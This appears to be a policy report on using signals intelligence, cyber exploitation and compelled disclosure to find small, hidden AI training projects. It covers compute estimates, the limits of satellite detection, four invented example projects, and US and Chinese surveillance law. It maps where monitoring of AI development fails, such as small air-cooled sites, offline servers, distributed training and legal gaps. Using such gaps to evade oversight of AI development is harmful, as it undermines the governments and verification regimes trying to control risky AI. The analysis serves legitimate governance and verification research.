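# Using signals and cyber intelligence to find small, hidden AI projects

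## What counts as a small hidden AI project, and why it is hard to see

Signals intelligence is information that governments obtain by intercepting communications or other electronic signals. Agencies have long used it against foreign armies, terrorist groups and weapons programmes, and some people who study how to control artificial intelligence (AI) now propose using it to find unannounced AI projects. It can be combined with network exploitation, which means secretly entering a computer or network to copy information, and compelled disclosure, a legal order that makes a company hand over data it holds about its customers. For example, a cloud provider, which rents out computers over the internet, might have to tell the government who rented a particular machine. Interception requires access to the signal, exploitation requires access to the machine, and compelled disclosure requires the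 company to be within the state's legal reach.

An agency hardly needs signals or cyber intelligence to find the biggest AI projects, because satellites can photograph their buildings. Projects too small to stand out in a photograph are harder to find. Developers train most AI models on graphics processors (GPUs), and a developer's computing power is usually measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. In this report, a small project is an AI development effort with fewer than about 1,000 H100-equivalents. A project is hidden if the agency does not know about it, whether because its owner conceals it or because nobody has noticed it. At the outset, the agency cannot tell which is the case.

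### Why anyone would look for a project this small

The leading developers work at a much larger scale. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which its paper *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) presents as an achievement in efficiency. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), the run took 2.788 million GPU-hours, against 30.84 million for Llama 3.1 405B, a comparable model from Meta. On 1,000 chips, the top of the small range, DeepSeek's run would take just under four months and Meta's three and a half years. So if DeepSeek's figures are right, which some people doubt, a project of that size with the training recipe could have reproduced one of the best open models of 2024. With eight chips, DeepSeek's run would take about forty years.

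Inventing the techniques used to train a large model has taken far less computing than the training itself. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 techniques used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, all of them for pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a mass of text. For each one, Barnett went back to the paper that introduced it, added up the operations used to train its models, and noted the hardware. About half of the 36 could have been developed on no more than eight H100s. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, came out of experiments on one machine with eight P100s, an older Nvidia chip. By Barnett's figures, all eight together had less than a tenth of the speed of a single H100.

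The result is similar when measured by total operations instead of hardware. About half the techniques needed no more operations than training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, which took roughly 10²¹. Eight H100s at full speed would perform that many in about 35 hours.

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, called a cluster of eight H100s "small enough to be effectively undetectable", since he knew of no mechanism that could reliably find all such clusters in the world. He added that he had not analysed the question himself. Finding every cluster is also a very demanding standard, and an agency that found one in five would still learn a good deal. Scher and Barnett both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers have drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligent AI, so they have a direct interest in whether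 a ban on research could hold.

Barnett's result is limited because he could count only the experiments that authors chose to publish. It leaves out failures, false starts, and whatever the big companies invented and kept to themselves. Many of the papers also tested only small models. Scher reports that industry practitioners see many ideas do well in small experiments and then scale poorly. He cites Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the benefit of several of the most consequential techniques differs between small and large training runs. A team with eight chips can produce a promising idea. But to learn whether it works at the frontier, the team needs a much bigger cluster or a partner who has one, and that makes the team easier to notice.

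The amount of hardware used for each new technique has roughly doubled every year, and Barnett calculated that if this continues, a typical new technique will need about 1,000 H100s by 2028. Frontier developers in 2025 already trained on 10 to 100 times that many. Barnett also noted that his totals come from researchers who had plenty of chips, and that people with fewer would probably learn to manage with less.

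The computing power needed to reach any fixed level of ability falls by about a factor of three a year, according to an estimate that Barnett cites. If that held, DeepSeek's two-month run would fit on 64 chips a little over three years after the original, and on eight chips after about five. The leaders would be far ahead by then, so the small project would be harmless if the danger lies in having the most capable system in the world. But if the danger lies in crossing a fixed line, such as the ability to help design a pathogen, the project would still cross it five years later, when many more people would be able to do the same.

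All of this assumes that AI will keep working roughly as it does now. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, thinks it will not. He takes the human cortex to be a more or less uniform learning algorithm that begins from random settings and must be simple enough for a rather small genome to specify. Yet it lets people invent farming, science and rockets, none of which evolution prepared them for. So there is at least one learning algorithm that reaches general intelligence, and nobody has worked out how it runs. Byrnes does not believe that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, will ever become superintelligent. He expects someone to find the brain-like algorithm instead, and loosely guesses that human-level AI will arrive in 5 to 25 years.

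Byrnes argues that the curves relating language models' performance to computing power can't be used to estimate what a brain-like system would need, because different algorithms get different amounts of performance out of the same computing power. The transformer and the LSTM, an older kind of network, already follow different curves. Based on his views about what the brain computes, he guesses that about one consumer gaming GPU would be enough both to train such a system from scratch and to run it. He thinks that once the method was known, tens of thousands of actors around the world could train a superintelligence.

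The argument depends mostly on the claim that a single GPU is enough, which Byrnes says he will not defend in the essay. He refers readers to an earlier post, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, which deals mainly with running such a system and only briefly with training one. Even if the whole argument about the cortex is right, the conclusion could still be wrong, because the first working version of a new algorithm would probably waste a lot of computing power. In that case, whoever had the largest clusters would get it working first, well before a gaming GPU was enough. Byrnes replies that very little work (perhaps 0 to 30 person-years) separates the first impressive version from a superhuman one, so there would be hardly any time in between. No measurements so far settle this question.

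Byrnes's argument changes what an agency would have to look for. Barnett's numbers imply that a small project is worrying because it supplies ideas to something larger, whereas Byrnes thinks a small project is enough by itself. The people he worries about work openly, playing with toy models and publishing their papers and code, so an agency could find all of them with a search engine. It would be harder to tell which of them had the right idea, and intercepting their email would help only if they knew it themselves.

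### Where physical detection gives out

In *How to Catch a GPU*, written for the Existential Risk Observatory, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) worked out how well satellites and similar methods can detect facilities as they get smaller. They wanted to find the size at which an international limit on AI would become unenforceable. Data centres are detectable mostly because of their cooling. Chips turn their electricity into heat, and much of the equipment that removes the heat stands outdoors, where a camera can see it.

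A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and sheds the heat through rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are economical only above 5 to 10 MW. The building needs only about 2,000 square metres. Among American commercial buildings, 43% of those above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of those at or below that size. A small building with an array of towers beside it is therefore unusual enough for analysts to look for. A facility a tenth of the size would draw only about 1 MW, too little to justify this equipment, so it would not stand out in this way.

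| H100-equivalents | Power draw | What stands outside | What else looks like that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | very few buildings of that size |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | air-cooled chillers on a roof or pad | hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, mid-size offices |
| 100 | about 0.1 MW | a few ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of American commercial buildings |

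At 100 H100-equivalents, the whole installation fits in a 12-metre container. An aircraft or drone takes sharper pictures than a satellite, but they still show only the outside.

The evidence for the 10 MW line is thinner than the table makes it look. It comes from a program that Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program caught every facility above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below it, which drew 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold rests on this one open analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. Still, the explanation from cooling equipment stands without the program, and it becomes more convincing as the building gets smaller. The table also assumes an owner who makes no effort to hide. Against one who does, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out undiscovered sites of 10,000 or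 even 100,000 H100-equivalents. (Records of electricity use fail in a similar way at small sizes.)

Counting chips would not reveal small projects either. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave something like a million unaccounted for. That is a useful upper limit for someone worried about giant secret data centres, but it does not constrain small projects, since a million chips would fill 125,000 eight-chip servers. Koopmanschap and Barten leave gaming GPUs, the hardware in Byrnes's scenario, out of their analysis.

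Scher and Thiergart (2024) concluded in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that governments should follow chips through the supply chain rather than rely on detecting secret data centres. One reason they gave is that distributed training, in which machines in different places work on one model together, lets many sites act as a single large one, so finding no large site proves little. Their approach needs governments to admit inspectors or accept chips that report their own location. An agency working against an unwilling owner has neither, so it turns to signals intelligence.

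Koopmanschap and Barten give signals intelligence one paragraph in an appendix and don't estimate the size at which it stops working. They rightly note that the distinctive traffic of a training run passes between chips inside the building, while the traffic that crosses the public internet is modest and intermittent, and a careful owner could suppress even that. But this applies only to watching network traffic for signs of a training run. An agency might also read people's messages, obtain a cloud company's records or copy files off a laptop. None of these methods depends much on the number of chips. For example, two people running a project together have to communicate however many GPUs they own.

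Scher's catalogue of ways to verify a ban on AI research includes this wider kind of collection and separates two jobs. One is to watch organisations and individuals already known to be capable of the work, using intercepted communications, human sources, and financial records that show chip rentals or hiring. The other is to discover unknown projects. He suggests starting that search with the people likely to do such research, much as agencies once searched for covert weapons programmes, and estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to the frontier. That number is manageable, but only while people do the research. Once AI systems can do most of it, Scher notes, they will be trivial to copy and considerably harder to detect. He also thinks AI research is harder to find than a weapons programme was, because chips and data centres are its only inputs with a notable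 physical footprint and research needs relatively few chips.

### Who is looking

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, recommends that various agencies monitor "foreign frontier AI projects" that may affect national security, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Such a plan sets priorities but gives agencies no new legal powers.

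On 4 October 2026 President Trump went further and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of AI policy as head of a new "Super Intelligence Force". "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI, and the job as described has little to do with spying. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the force will coordinate the federal effort to keep the United States in the lead, and will reach out to consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies. Its other members run the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology office and the government's personnel office. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described the role as leading discussions of domestic technology and economic policy.

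The force comes closest to the subject in its charter, which the Wall Street Journal obtained and Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* summarised. The members will review the risks of AI and how the government learns of breaches, hacks and other incidents, and will recommend how to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities". Clayton has 120 days to report, so his report is due around the start of February 2027 if that period began with the announcement. He has called the technology a "national security issue", according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026), but he was talking about competition between countries and arguing against a pause in development.

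There is no public evidence that any agency is searching for small AI projects, but agencies keep their targets secret, so this is only weak evidence that none is. The published wording is a little more informative. "Frontier" projects are the ones with the most chips, and the force's stated concerns are national leadership, incidents and relations with industry. An official who wanted to search for a small hidden project could probably justify it under "national security implications", but no public document states that aim.

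### Four example projects

General statements about what agencies can detect tend to be true of only some projects, so it helps to test them against specific examples. The four examples below are invented.

In Project A, a foreign company rents 64 GPUs from an American cloud provider. Its staff are abroad, but the GPUs are in the United States, in a publicly known data centre with thousands of other chips.

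Project B is a Chinese company with 500 AI chips in its own building and an ordinary internet connection. It is not a customer of any American firm, and the Chinese government is best placed to demand its records.

Project C is a group of volunteers in several countries who train one model across their own machines. Methods for doing this exist. Barnett mentions DiLoCo, a technique for training across separate sites, and INTELLECT-1, a model that used methods of this kind. The group has no building, and its size changes as people join and leave. Its machines have to keep exchanging updates over the internet throughout training.

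In Project D, one researcher in the United States uses an eight-GPU server, which she disconnects from every network after loading her data. She is a US person, a term that in American surveillance law mainly covers citizens, permanent residents and US companies.

The comparison of projects below assumes that every chip performs like one of DeepSeek's H800s and draws about a kilowatt, as in Koopmanschap and Barten's figures.

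| Project | Chips | Power draw | Time to repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64 rented GPUs | about 64 kW, inside the provider's data centre | 5 years |
| B | 500 | about 500 kW | 7 to 8 months |
| C | varies | scattered across homes and offices | varies, and longer than the same chips would take in one place |
| D | 8 | about 8 kW | 40 years |

Project B is the only one that could build a large model from scratch in a reasonable time. The others would more likely test new techniques or adapt a model that someone else had already trained, which generally takes much less computing power than the original training. B also comes closest to the Action Plan's "foreign frontier AI projects", but it has only a quarter of the chips that DeepSeek used in 2024, so it is not really at the frontier. A is foreign but far from the frontier. C is partly foreign, to a degree that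 changes as people join and leave. D is neither foreign nor at the frontier, and if Byrnes is right about the gaming GPU, her server has several times the computing power she would need.

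## What United States law lets agencies collect

An American agency would need a law or a presidential order that permits it to read Project A's files or Project D's email. Which one applies depends on who and where the target is and what the government already suspects, not on the number of GPUs involved.

Most of the rules come from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Congress passed it in 1978, after a Senate committee found that the executive branch had spied for years on people in the United States because of their political views. The act created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose eleven judges hear the government's applications in secret. Originally a judge had to approve every target separately. In 2008 Congress added Section 702, which removed that requirement for foreigners abroad who use American communications companies. An AI project outside the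 United States may well use one of those companies, if only for email, so Section 702 is the first authority to consider.

### How Section 702 works

Each year, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submit a certification that sets out the subjects on which they want to collect intelligence. They attach rules for choosing targets and for handling and searching what the agencies collect. The court decides whether the certification and rules satisfy the statute and the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches, and reviews how well the agencies followed earlier rules. It never approves a list of targets. It sometimes rejects a certification, as in February 2025, when it turned down one on drug trafficking because two agencies' rules left out the stricter test that FISA applies to information about Americans. It approved a corrected version seven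 weeks later. These details come from the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the American agencies.

Once a certification is in force, analysts choose the targets. Only the National Security Agency (NSA), which carries out most American signals intelligence, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) do this. An analyst picks a selector, an identifier such as an email address or phone number that the target uses. The analyst must have reason to believe that the user is a non-US person outside the United States, and that the selector is likely to yield a kind of foreign intelligence that an approved certification covers. The analyst records the facts behind each judgement, and Justice Department lawyers review every NSA targeting decision. The target must also meet a need on the government's list of intelligence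 priorities.

ODNI estimated that there were 349,823 targets in 2025, about a fifth more than the 291,824 in 2024. A target can be a person, a company or a group.

The selector requirement limits how an agency could use Section 702 to look for small projects. An agency cannot send a cloud provider a description, such as "foreign customers who rent more than 50 GPUs", and ask for the names, because a description is not a selector and the statute does not permit bulk collection. The agency has to know of somebody first, and can then look for others through that person's communications. For example, one known engineer's email may reveal colleagues, some of whom may qualify as targets themselves.

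After choosing the selectors, the government serves a provider with a directive, which orders the provider to help. The provider can contest the directive before the surveillance court. If the provider refuses to comply, the government can ask the court to compel it, and the court can punish continued refusal as contempt.

Collection then takes one of two routes. Companies that run accounts, such as email services, hand over the messages to and from a selector. Telecommunications carriers that operate the internet's backbone, the high-capacity lines between networks, help the NSA pick the selector's messages out of passing traffic. The NSA could once also use the backbone route to collect emails that mentioned a target's address but were neither to nor from the target. The agency gave up this "about" collection in 2017, and Congress barred it soon afterwards but left the government a way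 to restart it. The 2024 renewal law removed that option, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). This is a loss for anyone looking for hidden projects, because "about" collection could have revealed previously unknown people discussing a project the agency already knew about.

The agencies also collect messages that Americans write to targets. Minimization rules govern what the agencies may keep and share, and reports normally replace an American's name with a phrase such as "a US person". Under the querying rules, any search of the stored material must be reasonably likely to retrieve foreign intelligence. An FBI agent who wants to search for an American by name must also write a justification and get approval from a supervisor or a lawyer.

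The FBI ran 119,383 searches of Section 702 data for information about Americans in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025, according to FBI figures collected in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). In February 2025, a federal district court became the first court to rule that these searches generally require a warrant. The case is now on appeal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*.

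### A law that has lapsed and still operates

Section 702 expired at the end of 12 June 2026, along with the rest of Title VII of FISA. Congress has always given the section an expiry date. The 2024 renewal set it at 20 April 2026, and lawmakers later moved it to 12 June. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight*, reported a failed House vote and a dispute over who should lead the intelligence agencies in the interim. Democratic support for the law collapsed after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official, for the role, according to Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*.

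Collection under Section 702 continued after the statute expired. When Congress created Section 702, it provided that any order or directive in force at expiry would stay in force until its own end date. The surveillance court approved the latest certifications on 17 March 2026, according to the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal advocacy group, so the agencies can continue collecting until 17 March 2027. Nobody outside the government can check the terms, because the court's opinion remains secret. Baratta (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that the deadline for a declassification review passed in September.

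In mid-November the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, told Congress that the lapse had caused no substantial decline in the number of foreign communications collected, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, which drew on The Intercept's coverage. That would be expected while the March certifications last. Clayton still wanted a quick renewal because he feared that internet companies would begin to refuse to cooperate.

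Companies that argued their directives had expired with Section 702 would have a weak case. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) notes that the transition rules keep existing directives binding and continue to protect companies from customer lawsuits. After a forerunner of Section 702 expired in February 2008, a company argued that its directive had expired too, but the surveillance court held that the directive was still binding. McDaniel's *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026) reports that advocates on all sides expected new challenges to fail. Some lawmakers worried more that a company might hand over nothing while its case was pending.

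After 17 March 2027 the government would generally need a court order for each target, with the evidence that FISA required in 1978. The court's individual orders covered about 606 targets in 2025, compared with nearly 350,000 under Section 702. Two senior Republican senators, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, wrote to the Secretary of State before the lapse, asking him to have the agencies look for other ways to collect on the targets they would lose and, if necessary, to draft an executive order to fill the gap.

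The House voted 235 to 191 on 29 April to renew the law until April 2029, but the Senate voted 52 to 47 on 5 June against taking up the renewal. After the November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January, the law's supporters began trying to pass a renewal before the new members arrive. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, urged Republicans to "take the win", according to Mother Jones' *Top intelligence Democrat says GOP should renew spy program* (2026). Mark Warner, his counterpart in the Senate, said renewal could pass this year only as part of a larger bill. The obvious candidate is the annual defence authorisation bill, and *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) described pressure on its negotiators to include the renewal.

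Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) announced a letter against that plan that it and 26 other groups signed. They want a separate debate and, above all, a warrant before agents search the collected data for Americans. On the other side, the Attorney General, Clayton and the CIA's director wrote to congressional leaders asking for action by 9 December, according to *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill* by the opinion blogger Locke Step. In early December Congress had still not restored the law. Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA* reported that congressional leaders were considering whether to merge the defence bill with one that funds the government.

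The warrant dispute has little bearing on foreign AI projects, because the proposed warrant would protect only Americans. The lapse matters more, because an agency would have to ask the court for a certification on AI, and the statute that let it ask has expired.

### Whether AI counts as foreign intelligence

FISA's definition of foreign intelligence information has two parts. The first lists dangers: attack by a foreign power, sabotage, international terrorism, the spread of weapons of mass destruction, spying and, since 2024, the international drug trade. AI is not on the list. The second part is much broader and covers information about a "foreign power or foreign territory" that relates to American defence, security or foreign affairs.

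A strict reader might object that a private company is neither a power nor a territory. But what a company is building in another country is information about that country in an ordinary sense, and the White House has already described AI as a matter of national security. An official could probably fit almost any foreign AI project of interest under the second part. (Information about an American must meet a harder test: it has to be necessary to the national interest in question, where information about a foreigner need only relate to it.)

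The certifications are narrower than the definition. ODNI lists four subjects that the court has approved to date:

- foreign governments and related entities
- counterterrorism
- weapons of mass destruction
- drugs

An AI laboratory run by a foreign ministry of defence falls under the first. A team training a model to design pathogens for a weapon could fall under the third. A private foreign start-up building a general-purpose model, with no tie to its government, fits none of them, even if American officials consider it dangerous. Much depends on the meaning of "related entities", and no public description defines how close a company must be to its government to count as one.

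Congress added drugs to the definition of foreign intelligence in April 2024, and the agencies had a working certification for them in April 2025. The government might not need to change the definition to collect on AI, because its looser second part may already be enough. But it would still need a certification, which would require Section 702 to be restored.

### Which companies have to help

Directives bind only an "electronic communication service provider". Until 2024 the term covered telephone and internet carriers, email and messaging services, other communications companies with access to people's messages, and companies that offer the public computer storage or processing over a network. A firm that rents out GPUs over the internet sells processing to the public, so it seems to have fallen under the pre-2024 wording, although no published ruling appears to test this.

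Many data centre operators provide only a building, electricity and cooling, and their tenants bring their own servers. One company, whose name the government has kept secret, resisted a surveillance directive by arguing that it was not an electronic communication service provider. The surveillance court agreed in 2022. The court of review, which hears appeals from it, upheld the ruling in 2023 and left any change in the law to Congress. The New York Times reported in 2024 that the company was a data centre operator.

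Congress made the change that April, adding any other service provider with "access to equipment that is being or may be used to transmit or store" communications. The new wording exempts hotels and similar places, dwellings, community facilities and restaurants. Read literally, it covers the landlord of a server hall, since the tenants' machines can store communications. Critics pointed out that it would also cover the landlord of an ordinary office building. The Justice Department told senators that it would use the wording only for the type of company in the court dispute, but that promise is not in the statute, so a later Attorney General could drop it.

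Congress had not narrowed the definition by the time Title VII lapsed, so the 2024 wording still governs the directives now in force. That wording probably covers both GPU rental firms, under the old clause, and data-centre landlords, under the new one. A 2026 Senate bill, S. 3893, would narrow the definition and add a warrant requirement.

The provider definition determines whom the government can order to help. It does not make every customer of such a company a lawful target, because the government still has to name a foreign target abroad and stay within a certification.

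### The alternatives and what each requires

Outside Section 702, an agency has a choice of older powers, most of which require evidence against a particular person.

| Authority | What it yields | Who approves | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 702 (while the March 2026 orders last) | messages and records from companies in the United States | the surveillance court approves yearly rules; agencies pick targets | a foreigner abroad, and likely foreign intelligence on a certified subject |
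| FISA Titles I and III | interception and physical searches inside the United States | the surveillance court, target by target | probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and uses the account or place |
| FISA Title IV | who contacted whom, when and for how long, without content | the surveillance court | an investigation to obtain foreign intelligence that does not concern a US person, or one into terrorism or spying |
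| FISA Title V | for new investigations, records of transport carriers, hotels, storage units and car hire | the surveillance court | specific facts suggesting a foreign power or its agent |
| National security letter | subscriber, billing, bank and credit records | the FBI itself | relevance to a terrorism or counterintelligence investigation |
| Court order for stored records | account and connection records, without content | an ordinary judge | specific facts showing that the records matter to a criminal investigation |
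| Search warrant | stored content, devices, premises | an ordinary judge | probable cause to expect evidence of a crime |
| Executive Order 12333 | communications and computers abroad | the agency, under rules the Attorney General approves | a foreign intelligence need |

Titles I and III are usually called traditional FISA. Probable cause means, roughly, facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe the claim. The statute defines a foreign power mainly as a foreign government, an organisation controlled by a foreign government, a terrorist group, or a foreign body that spreads weapons of mass destruction. A private foreign AI company with no such connection doesn't qualify, so the court could not approve a wiretap on it, however capable its model.

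The government must also connect the target to the particular account or place. In January 2025 the court refused an FBI application because the evidence did not show that a foreign power was using, or was about to use, each of the places the FBI wanted to monitor. The court might also refuse an applicant who knew that a foreign military was renting GPUs in a data centre but could not say which ones. In one exception to the need for a court order, the Attorney General alone can approve surveillance of lines that only foreign powers use, or the collection of technical signals from property that a foreign power openly and exclusively controls. That might cover a server room in an embassy, which is an unlikely place for a secret AI project.

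Title IV has a lower threshold. For a foreign target, the government only needs to be conducting an investigation to obtain foreign intelligence, and no certification restricts the subject. However, the government can collect only metadata, which is data about a communication such as its sender, recipient, time and size. It rarely uses Title IV. ODNI counted one order in 2025, under which the government collected 19,484 phone numbers, email addresses and other identifiers.

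An agency that starts investigating a hidden AI project today generally cannot use Title V to get a cloud company's customer records. Until March 2020 the government could ask the court for "any tangible thing" relevant to a foreign intelligence investigation. That power then expired, except for investigations that had already begun or that concern offences from before that date. In newer investigations the government can get records only from airlines and other carriers, hotels, storage firms and vehicle rental companies. ODNI has identified no orders under this narrower version.

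The FBI can issue national security letters, a type of administrative subpoena, without asking a judge. It can use them to make a communications company identify an account holder and supply the account's billing and connection records. It can also use them to make a bank show who paid whom, which might reveal a large monthly payment to a GPU rental company. The FBI can't use the letters to get the content of messages or files. It can issue them only for an investigation into international terrorism or foreign spying, so it would first need grounds for that investigation.

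In criminal investigations, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 sets stricter requirements for more sensitive data. A subpoena is enough for a customer's name, address and means of payment. To get more detailed records, investigators must show a judge specific facts showing that the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation. For the content of stored files and messages, prosecutors in practice need a search warrant. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, these rules apply whether an American provider keeps the data at home or abroad. Live interception requires a wiretap order, which the law allows only for listed crimes and only when ordinary methods have failed or seem unlikely to work.

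Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981 to set general rules for the intelligence agencies, covers foreign collection that FISA does not reach. The NSA needs neither court approval nor a certification to intercept a radio link in Asia or copy files from a foreigner's server in Europe, but the intelligence must meet a priority on the government's list.

A second order, Executive Order 14086 of 2022, adds limits that protect foreigners too. Collection must be proportionate, and agencies may take foreign trade secrets to protect national security but not to give American companies a commercial advantage. That distinction would matter for AI, because the same stolen file could contain both evidence that a project is dangerous and techniques an American competitor could use to train a better model.

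Agencies can also buy personal records from data brokers, which collect and resell them. These purchases require none of the kinds of orders in the table. The groups that signed the November letter want Congress to close what they call the data broker loophole.

### Why a lawful American project gives no probable cause

For a project that Americans run inside the United States, agencies need either a warrant from a judge, which requires probable cause to expect evidence of a crime, or an order from the surveillance court, which requires probable cause to believe that the target is an agent of a foreign power.

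Training an AI model is not a federal crime. No federal law requires a person to register eight GPUs or get permission to run them, so a warrant application that described the training in full would not describe an offence. Keeping the project secret is not an offence either, because Americans have no general duty to tell the government about their research. The application would fail even if the judge shared the agent's worries about what the model might do.

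The surveillance court's test is no easier to meet. For a US person, acting as an agent of a foreign power means something like spying, sabotage or terrorism on its behalf, and the act forbids the court to base that finding solely on activities that the First Amendment protects, such as speech and publication. Exchanging ideas with foreign colleagues and publishing code would not make a researcher an agent of a foreign power.

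If Byrnes is right that one gaming GPU is enough for a dangerous AI, everything a person did before the AI became dangerous could be legal. In that case, even an agent who was certain of what the person was doing would have no crime to cite in a warrant application. Some people have proposed a new offence to fill this gap.

Some other wrongdoing can supply probable cause. The researcher might have stolen model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, from her employer. She might have shipped chips abroad in breach of export controls, or paid for her computing with a stolen card. She might be secretly working for a foreign intelligence service. An investigator looking for evidence of such an act would find the AI project as a side effect. Nobody has data on how often hidden projects involve these acts, so it is unclear how often investigators would find them this way.

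### The four projects

Project A, the foreign company that rents 64 GPUs from an American provider, seems to fit Section 702 well. The company is not a US person, its staff are abroad, and the government can almost certainly direct the provider to assist. The statute depends on the user's location, so it can apply even though the chips are in the United States. However, collection must also fall under a certification. If the company belongs to a foreign government or works closely with one, analysts can use the certification on foreign governments. If it is purely private, no known certification covers it, and Title I is also unavailable because the company is not a foreign power.

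Agencies could still use a Title IV order to see which addresses connect to the rented machines. They could also collect from the foreign staff in their home country under Executive Order 12333. However, if the company set up an American subsidiary to sign the rental contract, that subsidiary would be a US person despite its foreign owner. Analysts could still target the staff abroad, but not if their real purpose was to spy on a particular person or company inside the United States.

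Of the projects considered here, Project B, the Chinese company with 500 chips of its own, could do the most with its own hardware and has the least protection under American law. An agency would collect on it under Executive Order 12333. The company has no account with an American firm, so a directive would obtain little except traffic that happens to cross an American backbone line or messages to people who use American email. The lapse of Section 702 therefore makes almost no difference. Executive Order 12333 requires no certification, so it doesn't matter whether the company has ties to the Chinese government. An agency would need a reason based on the government's priorities, and the Action Plan's wording comes close to providing one.

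Project C, the volunteers in several countries, is the hardest to classify. FISA counts an unincorporated association as a US person if a substantial number of its members are American citizens or permanent residents, but it gives no percentage. If a fifth of the volunteers were American, lawyers could argue either way, and the answer might change as people joined and left. If the group counted as a US person, an agency could not target the group itself under Section 702, but it could target individual foreign members abroad, one selector at a time, provided a certification covered them. A volunteer project with no government behind it would raise the same problem as a private Project A.

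The Americans in the group would still have some exposure, because their messages to a targeted foreign member would go into the database, and the FBI could later search for them by name under the rules described above. An American volunteer who lives abroad has less protection than before the lapse. Section 704, another part of Title VII, used to require a court order before an agency collected overseas from an American abroad. Those orders lasted at most 90 days, so none from before 12 June can still be in effect. Executive Order 12333 still requires a similar finding of probable cause that the person is an agent of a foreign power, but the Attorney General makes that finding instead of a judge.

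No authority covers Project D. The researcher is a US person in the United States, which rules out Section 702 and, for practical purposes, Executive Order 12333. She has committed no crime and serves no foreign power, so neither an ordinary judge nor a FISA judge could approve an order against her. The FBI could send a national security letter only if her records were relevant to an investigation into terrorism or spying. If she wrote to a foreign colleague who was a Section 702 target, the government would have her side of the exchange, but an FBI agent who wanted to search for her name would have to explain in writing why the search was likely to turn up foreign intelligence.

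## What Chinese law lets the state demand

No American authority covers Project D, the lone researcher with eight GPUs. If she lived in Shanghai, an intelligence officer with an identity card and his agency's approval could question her and take her files without showing a judge evidence of a crime. He would have to be on an intelligence task, but Chinese law defines intelligence so loosely that an official could probably describe a search for dangerous AI as one.

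The officer's power comes from the National Intelligence Law of 2017. Foreign governments have argued about this law for years while deciding whether to exclude Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, and TikTok, the video app of the Chinese company ByteDance. Most of the argument is about whether Beijing can use the law to make Chinese companies spy abroad. Several less prominent laws on networks and data matter at least as much for finding small AI projects inside China.

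### The National Intelligence Law

The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress passed the National Intelligence Law in June 2017 and amended it in April 2018. The amended version still seems to be current, since JETRO's *中華人民共和国国家情報法* (2026), a translation that Japan's trade promotion agency updated in March, includes no later change. It is the first public law on China's intelligence work, according to Carlsson's *Kinas underrättelselag* (2025), a briefing from the Swedish National China Centre. The law gives powers to the state security organs, the intelligence branches of the police and military intelligence.

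Article 7 has had most of the attention. In the Chinese text, the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国国家情报法* (2017), it obliges every organisation and citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with" state intelligence work "according to law". They must also keep any secrets of that work that they learn. Article 14 allows the agencies to call on organisations and citizens for whatever help is necessary. (The Chinese verb, *yaoqiu*, can mean either "ask" or "demand".)

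Article 16 is the most useful to an agency that has already found a project. An officer who has approval and shows identification may enter restricted places, question organisations and individuals, and read or take relevant files, materials and objects. A locked server room would presumably count as a restricted place, and a hard disk as an object. Under Article 17, the agencies may also requisition vehicles, communications equipment and buildings, if they return them and pay. Article 15 permits "technical reconnaissance measures", which generally means covert surveillance such as wiretapping, after "strict approval procedures". The law does not specify who approves them.

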